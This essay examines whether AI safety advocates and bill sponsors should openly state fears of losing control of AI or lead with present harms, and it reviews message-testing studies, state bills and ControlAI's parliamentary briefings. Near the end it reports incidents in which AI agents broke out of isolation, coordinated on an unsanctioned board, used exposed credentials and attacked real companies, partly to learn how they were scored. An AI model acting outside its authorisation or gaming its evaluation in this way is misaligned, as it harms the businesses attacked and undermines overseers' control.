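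A message about a present harm can also change people's views on policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment on 2,142 Americans. Those who read about AI's environmental damage became more supportive of regulation, while those who read about its environmental benefits became less supportive.

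This is fairly good evidence that present harms concern people more than extinction does, at least in surveys. It is much weaker support for Scott Wiener's choice to talk about pathogens and cyberattacks, rather than models acting on their own, when he discussed SB 1047. Testing that choice would require comparing misuse with loss of control, and extinction is a poor substitute for loss of control. A voter who is unconcerned about extinction might still be alarmed that an AI agent broke into another company's systems.

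The results don't fully support Doug Fiefia's choice either. He told the Utah committee about a teenager who confided in a chatbot, but according to the essay, the Social Change Lab's trial didn't cover children with AI companions.

### Support for the rules without the fear

Sponsors may not need to choose between dangers as much as these scores suggest. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show their reactions to messages about AI. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The measures included federal testing of AI systems, incident reports, a kill switch and letting states pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.

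If that is right, a sponsor who hides her fear of losing control of AI to protect a bill on incident reporting may be taking an unnecessary risk. But focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no figures and doesn't say who paid for the work. Participants also heard an opposing script that Engagious describes as full of weak arguments, and a well-funded opponent could probably write a better one.

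The second round is more informative about loss of control. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. They stopped dismissing catastrophic risk as fearmongering.

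Engagious changed other parts of the script too, so the breach may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a lack of examples may have caused some of the public's resistance to talk of loss of control, and advocates now have at least one example.

The script also deliberately put present harms first. Engagious had expected that it would need to gain credibility by starting with problems such as jobs and harm to children before it introduced catastrophic risks. Participants heard about all the dangers before they heard about the laws. A critic might still call this order manipulative, but by the standards applied to Fiefia's speeches, the script emphasized present harms without omitting catastrophic risks.

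*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, describes a study of 1,200 Americans. Fear made people see AI as riskier, but showing them that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for winning their support for it.

Belief in the disputed danger is also common. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). But the LessWrong essay cites a Seismic Foundation survey in five countries in which concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The two surveys covered different populations and may have used quite different questions, so neither result refutes the other.

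Few of these people do anything, which is a problem for campaigners. In February 2026 PauseAI, which campaigns openly about extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest so far. The essay contrasts this with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. That comparison is unfair, because signing a petition takes much less time than going to a protest.

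As a counterexample, the essay cites ControlAI, whose team of three used warnings about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. A message that fails to draw a crowd may still persuade legislators, who have staff to check the argument and can ask questions.

People who come to hear the full argument can take it seriously. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, 96% called existential risk from AI a global priority. But people who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical voters, and Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey report.

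### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Like Nicolas Kayser-Bril, some critics of open talk about extinction think that it distracts people from present harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (PNAS, 2025), reports three pre-registered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various dangers worried them.

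Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is strong evidence against one version of the distraction theory, which holds that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they read about last. It doesn't settle the other versions. Legislatures have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space, so attention to extinction could still leave less room for deepfakes even if every reader cares about both. Reading a headline is also a much weaker experience than years of campaigning.

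This result gives a bill's sponsor one less excuse for not mentioning loss of control, because raising that risk doesn't make her audience less concerned about hackers or harm to children, at least in the short run.

### When people notice a hidden motive

Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier studied hidden motives in business in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Journal of Consumer Psychology, 2003). Companies often support good causes and say they do it for the public, although it also helps them sell things. In two experiments, Forehand and Grier varied the motives a company stated and how obvious its own benefit was.

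People rated the company lowest when it obviously stood to gain but claimed to be acting purely for the public. They minded the pretence much more than the gain itself, and a company could limit the damage by admitting that the campaign was also good for business. In the second experiment, the damage was greatest when people thought about the company's reasons before rating it.

A sponsor who talks only about hackers is a little like that company, and the second experiment suggests she would face a backlash if people were prompted to question her motives. Most people who hear a speech about hackers won't wonder why the senator gave it until an opponent's advertisement or an article like The Dossier's prompts them to. Somebody in politics usually has a good reason to raise that question, which is less often true in a supermarket.

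But a senator who fears rogue AI isn't comparable to the company in the experiments, because the senator is hiding only a second worry about public safety. The company was hiding self-interest, which people have learned to watch for in companies. The experiments fit OpenAI's child-safety coalition much better, because OpenAI had a business interest in the rules.

There are other reasons for caution. Voters may be less shocked than customers, because they expect politicians to choose the arguments that persuade. A voter who likes a senator's party may forgive her almost anything, and one who dislikes it never trusted her. Forehand and Grier also asked people to judge a company, whereas a legislator has to judge a bill as well as its sponsor, and may vote for the bill despite disliking the sponsor.

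The evidence is mixed on whether people care who is speaking. Brodeur and colleagues found that the messenger made little difference to how people reacted to claims about AI and the environment. In the Engagious focus groups, warnings from AI executives did not sway conservatives. Neither study tested a messenger with a hidden motive, so they show only that people sometimes, but not always, consider the source of a warning.

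### Andrew Ng on message testing

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online and invests in AI companies, is one critic who explicitly distinguishes open from tactical warnings. In *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a March 27 letter in his newsletter, The Batch (2026), he deeply disagrees with people who sincerely worry about a specific danger such as human extinction, but says, "I respect their intellectual honesty". He is concerned about organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI.

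Andrew Ng cites a large study by a UK group, probably the Social Change Lab's trial. According to gu-log's summary of his argument, *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'*, Ng says the study found that warnings about extinction were ineffective, but that messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and child safety worked. He accepts that these are real concerns but objects to groups exploiting them for their own benefit. He includes in this criticism big AI companies that call AI dangerous to hold back open-source competitors.

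Ng is right that some of this research exists to help campaigners. In its funding proposal, the lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could "use immediately", messaging advice for at least two advocacy organisations and briefings for at least five funders. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a web summary of the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues, describes its subject as "reframing" communication about AI risk to mobilise the public. The LessWrong essayist, who thinks the bigger risks matter, is even more open, telling advocates that "narrow harms open wide doors".

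None of these documents is secret, however, and choosing the message that works best is not in itself dishonest. What a group asks for reveals more than which message it picks. Suppose a group that fears rogue AI learns that people care most about the environment. It could start campaigning for data centres to report their water use, which would be honest advocacy for a new cause. But if it talks about water and then asks people to support tests of whether models copy themselves, it is doing what Ng describes. The essay partly concedes this problem, calling the overlap between the rules people want for familiar harms and those that frontier AI needs the "least proven" part of the argument.

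Ng's letter is poor evidence of a backlash, though, because he worries that these messages will persuade the public. According to gu-log, he compares them to the campaign against nuclear power, in which, he says, oil companies exaggerated a real risk until the public turned against the technology. Coal was used instead, and he cites an estimate that the resulting air pollution caused millions of early deaths.

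Admitting a fear of extinction wouldn't have won a bill's sponsor Ng's support either, though he would have respected her candour. He supports a White House proposal to override state laws that restrict AI development.

### The political record

If people punish a sponsor for hiding motives and the backlash spreads to other bills, AI safety bills should do worse after someone exposes those motives. So far, there is very little American evidence that could show this.

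Neither the White House, in its memo on Utah's HB 286, nor the House speaker, Mike Schultz, accused Fiefia of deceiving anyone, so the bill is a weaker example of backlash against deception than it seems. Schultz objected to the bill's scope, which he could have read in the text. Utah Republicans then chose Fiefia over a sitting senator, which suggests he had not lost their trust.

California's record doesn't support the theory either. Despite the accusations over SB 1047, Wiener got SB 53 through the same legislature a year later. SB 53 was a much lighter law, though, so suspicion may still have limited what he could pass.

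Being open about the disputed reason hasn't protected people from the accusation either. In September 2026, researchers at AI companies stated that reason plainly. SmarterArticles reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Neither used child safety or terrorism as cover, but some opponents still called the warnings a pretext for giving the state more power.

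Candour can still be useful, because accusations are easy to make and their political effect depends on how many people believe them. In Britain, at least, the open warnings don't seem to have discredited regulation. Opinium's poll for LBC that month found that 69% of adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. It also found that 37% wanted a pause in developing the most powerful systems until better safeguards were in place, and another 18% wanted development to stop altogether. Almost a quarter said the warnings had led them to use AI less or give it up. These results don't look like a backlash against doomsayers, though people are unreliable judges of why they changed a habit, and a single poll can't show what they thought before the warnings.

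Leicht wants safety advocates to make a deal with the technology investors and officials around the Trump administration. He has a different explanation for why David Sacks so often criticised effective altruists and safety advocates, when other critics of AI were far more hostile to technology. Part of it is that there were "no AI safety senators", so attacking the movement was politically safe. He argues that if Sacks had been as dismissive about jobs or mental health, powerful Republicans who care about those subjects would have turned on him.

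On Leicht's account, opponents choose targets that have few political allies, and whether those targets have been honest makes little difference. He also blames old feuds in Silicon Valley and the safety movement's own mistakes.

His theory fits the memo on HB 286 quite well, since the memo condemned a child-safety bill without mentioning children, although a one-sentence memo leaves out most things. The theory can also be tested. Safety advocates gained some allies in Congress when the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus started in November 2026. If Leicht is right, attacks on safety advocates should now become rarer or more careful, however open the advocates are about their reasons. If the attacks are a response to concealment, the new allies shouldn't make much difference.

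### Disliking the remedy

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay argue in *Solution Aversion* (2014, Journal of Personality and Social Psychology) that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions.

In one of their experiments, Republicans and Democrats read the same scientific statement about how much global temperatures would rise. Some then read about a remedy that involved government regulation, and others about one that relied on the free market. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

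Conservatives aren't the only ones who do this. In another experiment, people who favoured gun control played down how common violent break-ins were when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

A legislator who hates regulation may reject an AI bill whichever risk its sponsor cites. He calls rogue AI science fiction and bioweapons scenarios far-fetched, which is how eight members of Congress described SB 1047's "extreme misuse scenarios". If he learns that the sponsor privately cares more about one risk than the other, he has another reason to reject a bill he would have opposed anyway. He may sincerely feel deceived, but his accusation stems from his existing dislike of the bill.

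The Engagious focus groups contain a hint of this. Conservatives reacted better to specific measures, such as incident reports, than to "more regulation" in general. They had heard about the same dangers in both cases, so their reluctance was more about the remedy than the risk.

Because of solution aversion, complaints from a bill's opponents are weak evidence that concealment lost the bill any votes. But solution aversion can't explain every complaint, because some people who like a bill also dislike being misled about it. The groups that left OpenAI's coalition, for example, had already endorsed its proposals.

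### How to measure the cost of hiding a motive

A fairly cheap experiment could separate these explanations. It could use a version of Ruth Hale's imaginary bill, which would make AI developers watch for large transfers of model weights. All participants would read the same bill, hear one of two speeches by Hale, and then read a news article about her private emails, which show what she worries about most. The levels of support below are invented.

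| Group | Hale's speech | Her emails show that she mainly fears | Support for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers throughout | Only about hackers | Hackers | 60% |
| Hidden fear | Only about hackers | Rogue AI | 45% |
| Open fear | About hackers, but says rogue AI worries her more | Rogue AI | 50% |

Support was 60% in the group that didn't learn about Hale's fear of rogue AI, 50% in the group that heard her admit it, and 45% in the group that learned she had hidden it. Only 5 points of the 15-point drop are therefore a penalty for hiding her fear. The other 10 come from people who don't like a bill whose sponsor is afraid of rogue AI. Both groups that learned about her fear read the same article, so the embarrassment of having her emails in the news can't explain the difference between them.

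Two additions would make the experiment more useful:

- To test for solution aversion, half of each group could read a version of the bill that pays companies to secure their weights and doesn't penalise them for failing to. If the 5-point penalty disappears among people who dislike regulation, their real complaint was about the remedy.
- To test for wider damage, the researchers could come back a month later and ask about an AI safety bill from a different senator. A penalty that falls only on Hale is her own problem. If support for the other senator's bill drops as well, critics are right that one sponsor's silence can hurt the whole cause.

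Legislators and their staff would be better subjects than the public, though they are harder to recruit and may be less willing to admit that a speech influenced them.

Researchers could run a rougher test on real bills. States copy one another's AI laws, so sponsors in different legislatures make different speeches for nearly identical bills. Researchers could record which dangers each sponsor mentioned and compare how the bills did. But sponsors choose their arguments to suit their colleagues. A sponsor who faces a hostile chamber is more likely to keep quiet about loss of control, and her bill is also more likely to fail, so keeping quiet would seem to hurt a bill's chances even if it had no effect.

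The timing of disclosures would help with that problem. If an investigation reveals a sponsor's private reasons for a bill halfway through a session, researchers can compare the bill's support before and after the news with that of similar bills elsewhere over the same weeks. They would need to know how members had planned to vote before the news broke, which whip counts sometimes record. They would also need several such cases, because any single bill can fail for unrelated reasons.

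## Whether safety advocates should state their main reason

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the one on Ruth Hale's imaginary bill, so people who want laws on catastrophic AI risk have to decide how open to be without knowing how much it would hurt their cause. They have argued about this among themselves for years. Some think anyone who fears extinction should say so to every voter and legislator. Others would start with jobs, children or data centres and come to extinction later, if at all.

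### The accusation of lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every statement made is true. They had met many people in AI safety who took care to say nothing false but hid their wish for AI progress to stop, because they feared losing influence over more modest policies.

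Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards or pause once its models reach certain abilities. They complained that safety advocates praised these policies loudly but kept quiet about wanting a stop. When Leahy and Alfour then called for a stop themselves, people told them that most of the safety community disagreed.

A strong argument for advocates stating their main reason is that silence harms other people. An advocate who hides an unusual view to protect her reputation makes the view look rarer than it is, so the next person to state it looks stranger. Each advocate may gain a little influence by keeping quiet, but their combined silence hurts the cause they share.

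The word "lying" is harder to defend. One reader replied that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That isn't dishonest unless they misrepresent their preference. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the essay, complains about readers who said that omissions aren't lies. One of them pointed out that the courtroom oath has to add "the whole truth". But the oath also shows that people expect more from a witness than from someone in conversation, and an advocate who testifies to a committee is closer to a witness.

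Leahy and Alfour also had trouble showing what the silent people believed. They singled out Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop the idea of scaling policies. In the comments on the essay, Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if people built AI later and more slowly. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that many of the accused thought policies other than a pause could bring the risk below 10%. If so, they weren't hiding the belief that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them.

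### Soares on SB 1047

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a friendlier case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025). He had advised friends who were drafting California's SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. After the veto, one of them decided this advice had been completely wrong, because a slightly weaker bill might have become law.

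Soares drew the opposite lesson. He thinks people who really expected everyone to die wouldn't ask companies for annual reports, and that listeners notice the mismatch and find it "fishy". As evidence, he quotes Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who described AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a benefit to established companies.

Those quotations tell us little about SB 1047, because neither man had a vote on it. Zoe Lofgren understood that the bill was concerned with existential risk, and she complained to Scott Wiener about it. Still, Soares is right that a remedy has to address the danger its supporters fear. A sponsor who admits she is afraid of extinction has to explain how an incident report would help prevent it, but she can avoid that question by talking about hackers instead.

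His evidence that candour works comes mostly from private dinners and from the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the about seven national security professionals he and his co-author approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. This seriously weakens his evidence, because votes on bills are public. The friend who worked on SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements but pointed out that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

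### Briefing British lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI has better evidence, because it asked legislators to sign a statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes briefing members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of the lawmakers she met signed, although people had told ControlAI that none would sign a statement with such strong wording.

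*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that the number of signatories had grown to 125 parliamentarians by May 5, 2026, including 93 at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings. It puts the success rate among people who hadn't already supported the campaign at about 48.5%. Dividing 125 by 160 gives 78%, which is misleading because some parliamentarians signed without a meeting.

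The statement reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A member who doubts that AI could kill everyone could sign it on security grounds. But its first sentence mentions extinction, so readers can see what worries ControlAI.

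These are mostly ControlAI's own figures. The two authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and that ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found that it recruited supporters unusually fast. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to gain the support of 246 parliamentarians. But ControlAI's campaign has not yet led to a law, while Friends of the Earth's Big Ask helped to produce the Climate Change Act within three and a half years.

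*The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (Alfour, 2026) presented the signatures as strong evidence that the direct approach works. A commenter counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters at that point, then searched for what five of them had said about AI and found one speech on superintelligence. García Martínez herself warns that politicians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that her idea is stupid, so she looks for actions such as public support. By that standard a signature is some evidence of support, though signing is much easier for a politician than voting against her party.

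ControlAI's briefings also had no comparison group, because nobody briefed similar lawmakers about bioweapons and asked them to sign a similar statement. Doubters had predicted that talk of extinction would put off every British politician, and ControlAI has shown that it doesn't, but it hasn't shown that such talk wins more support than talk of misuse.

Harder requests have had less success so far. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, and that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. The bill defines such AI partly by its ability to subvert or displace human authorities, so loss of control is part of the definition. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to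 back the bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for November 13, without government support.

ControlAI hasn't always made extinction its main argument either. Alfour says that it began with short campaigns, including one on deepfakes, partly to get its funding started. A commenter called the deepfakes campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow down AI. Alfour denied that it was misleading. The guess doesn't prove anything about ControlAI's motive, but it shows that people can still hold a campaign on present harm against an organisation after it starts to speak more openly.

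### What to say first and what to hide

Other advocates think that warnings about extinction will never build a large movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people) makes this case and cites organisers in support. Alex McCoy of Humans First argues that AI safety can't match the industry's money unless it allies itself with groups that have power of their own. John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, says that existential risk is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

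The technology founder who argued on LessWrong that advocates shouldn't open with extinction takes a similar view, based partly on the Social Change Lab's trial. He would bet that a parent who starts by worrying about AI companions can come to understand the larger dangers. He may be right, but he doesn't show how many parents do.

Sherman told a journalist what worries him most, so his approach isn't concealment. García Martínez also chooses the order of her points carefully. She shows politicians the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories first, and explains how AI systems work before she says that some of them can scheme. She doesn't open a briefing by saying that AI could kill everyone, because she lacks the authority to make that claim alone and the politician will immediately ask how. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people to replace the term "existential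 risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes".

It matters more that listeners hear the main reason before they have to decide than that they hear it first. Someone who makes a film about lonely teenagers and chatbots can leave out rogue AI, because the audience isn't voting on frontier models. A witness who tells the same story to a committee that will vote that afternoon can't wait until next year to explain the other half of the bill. If Sherman asks worried parents to support tests of whether models copy themselves, he has to tell them what the tests are for when he asks.

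Leahy and Alfour would probably still object to the film if its makers wanted AI progress to stop and never said so anywhere. But an advocate can answer that objection by saying so plainly on her website, without bringing up extinction in every conversation.

### The Great American AI Act

An alliance built on everyday worries can also limit what its members can support. Anton Leicht told Transformer he fears that a popular movement would drop existential risk. His best example is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented in 2026.

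According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the draft ran to nearly 300 pages and offered a bargain. Congress would adopt a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, make them easier to enforce, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office. In return, federal law would preempt (override) many state laws on AI development, as the industry has long wanted.

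Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to the Public First network of political action committees, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements attacked preemption and linked it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and that one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He says they left out what the draft would do for safety.

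The draft did include the preemption that the advertisements attacked, and a short advertisement has to leave things out. But the omission matters more because a safety group made it. Someone who saw an AI safety group condemn the draft could easily conclude that it did nothing for safety.

Leicht thinks the group made two tactical choices. It expected a better bargain later, and it had joined an alliance of child safety groups, unions and populists who would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. The first is a respectable argument about catastrophic risk that the group could have made openly. If that was the main reason for opposing the draft, the advertisements cited present harm instead. Doug Fiefia's speeches in Utah did the same, but to pass a bill rather than defeat one.

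Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he describes his opponents' reasoning in his own words. He also says the draft probably would never have passed, so the advertisements may have done little harm. The group is still concerned about loss of control, since it supports Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act could test the alliance because it exempts state rules that protect minors. Groups that joined the alliance to defend child safety laws would have less reason to object, and the safety advocates would have to say whether they oppose preemption itself or only the terms offered for it.

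### When the evidence changes

Silva, the imaginary senator who talked only about bioweapons, would be in trouble if that danger came to look smaller. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a relevant randomised trial, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work in biology, some with help from AI models and some without. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

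Those figures are weak evidence that AI doesn't help novices, though a company that wanted an AI law repealed could easily quote them. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages come to four successes with AI help and five without, so one more success with AI would have made it a tie. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much late-2026 models would help a novice, and it didn't test trained biologists.

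Silva would have to explain all of this to her colleagues. She could cite cyberattacks instead, where the evidence of misuse is stronger. But if she knows about the trial, she can't honestly leave it out when she tells a committee that AI already helps amateurs make weapons.

The evidence for loss of control has grown stronger. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's review found that they had also used publicly exposed credentials on other services, according to Mondaq. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic then checked its own tests and disclosed that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations.

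Some of these incidents are stronger evidence than others. Anthropic attributed its case largely to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner that left the models with internet access they shouldn't have had, rather than to a deliberate escape. METR thought OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to find out how they were being scored. But in both cases, agents acted outside their authorisation against real businesses.

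The incidents drew politicians' attention. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and wrote of "AI models going rogue". Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that by September, lawmakers in the United States and Britain were promoting bans on superintelligent AI amid fears of systems escaping human control. Dunne, who denied having such fears, couldn't have used the incidents to defend her bill.

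Stating both reasons makes a law less likely to lose its public defence. Suppose the misuse case and the loss-of-control case each have a 30% chance of being discredited by new evidence within five years. A law with one stated reason then has a 30% chance of losing its defence. If the two chances are independent, a law with both has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3). The true figure would be higher because the chances aren't fully independent, since a long halt in AI progress would weaken both cases.

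If one of two reasons for a law fails, the other can support only the clauses it could justify alone. For example, a duty to report on internal use would be hard to defend if companies proved that they could reliably contain their models, even if hackers remained a serious threat.

### What openness would cost

Advocates could answer most of the charge of concealment and still lead with misuse. The simplest way is to state all of a bill's purposes in its text, as SB 53 does.

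But opponents can quote a purpose clause against the bill. If HB 286 had begun by saying that AI systems might evade human control, Fiefia would have had to defend that sentence on the House floor, and he might have lost members who came to vote for child safety. Some allies will also support a duty to guard model weights but refuse to endorse a finding about rogue AI. A sponsor who needs their votes may have to drop the finding, but she should then at least explain her main reason for the bill in the hearing.

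Legislative staff could also label the clauses that depend on loss of control, meaning those that fail the misuse-sufficiency test. For HB 286, one line on the quarterly reports would have been enough.

Labeling each clause with its purpose would show opponents which ones to cut. The labels could also be wrong, since many clauses serve more than one purpose. If drafters put them in the law itself, a company might argue that it need not report an employee who abused an internal model, because the reporting clause was labeled for a different purpose. A staff analysis is a safer place for the labels, though small legislatures may not have anyone with the expertise to write one.

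Advocacy groups could publish their funders before anyone asks. That would weaken attacks like the one The Dossier made on Utah's advocates. Leicht expects employees of AI companies to put large sums into politics once those companies go public. Voters would have good reason to want to know if industry money was paying for a campaign to regulate the industry.

Even people who demand candour have found it difficult to practise. In October 2023 ControlAI, which then didn't say who ran it, had a truck circle London's Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano and Sam Altman warning about AI. In a comment on Leahy and Alfour's essay, a colleague of Christiano's asked them to disclose any connection to ControlAI. By then ControlAI's website had named its director, who also worked at Conjecture, Leahy and Alfour's company. Another commenter defended anonymity, arguing that people who speak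 about politics may need protection from unfair retaliation.

Some donors would stop giving if they had to be named, and disclosure can also make a group easier to dismiss. Leicht warns that opponents can easily raise money against a small, tightly knit cluster of funders once they can identify it. A safety group that names its donors will be at a disadvantage if an industry coalition hides its own, so a disclosure rule for both sides would be fairer than a voluntary promise. The rule could exempt small donors, who have the most to fear from retaliation and the least influence.

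Finally, a law could set a date for its own review and list the questions reviewers must ask. For misuse, they could ask whether a trial like Hong and colleagues' gives the same result with newer models. For loss of control, they could ask how often companies' agents acted outside their authorisation and how long it took to stop them. Sponsors would have to write these questions when the bill passed, which would make it hard to invent a new justification later.

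Review dates give opponents another chance to weaken the law, and a company may put off expensive security work if it thinks the rules will be gone in three years. Five years without a disaster could also mean either that the law worked or that the danger was never large. If the law expires unless the legislature renews it, that uncertainty would end it. It would be safer to require a review and a public vote on its findings, and to keep the law in force until a majority decides to change it.
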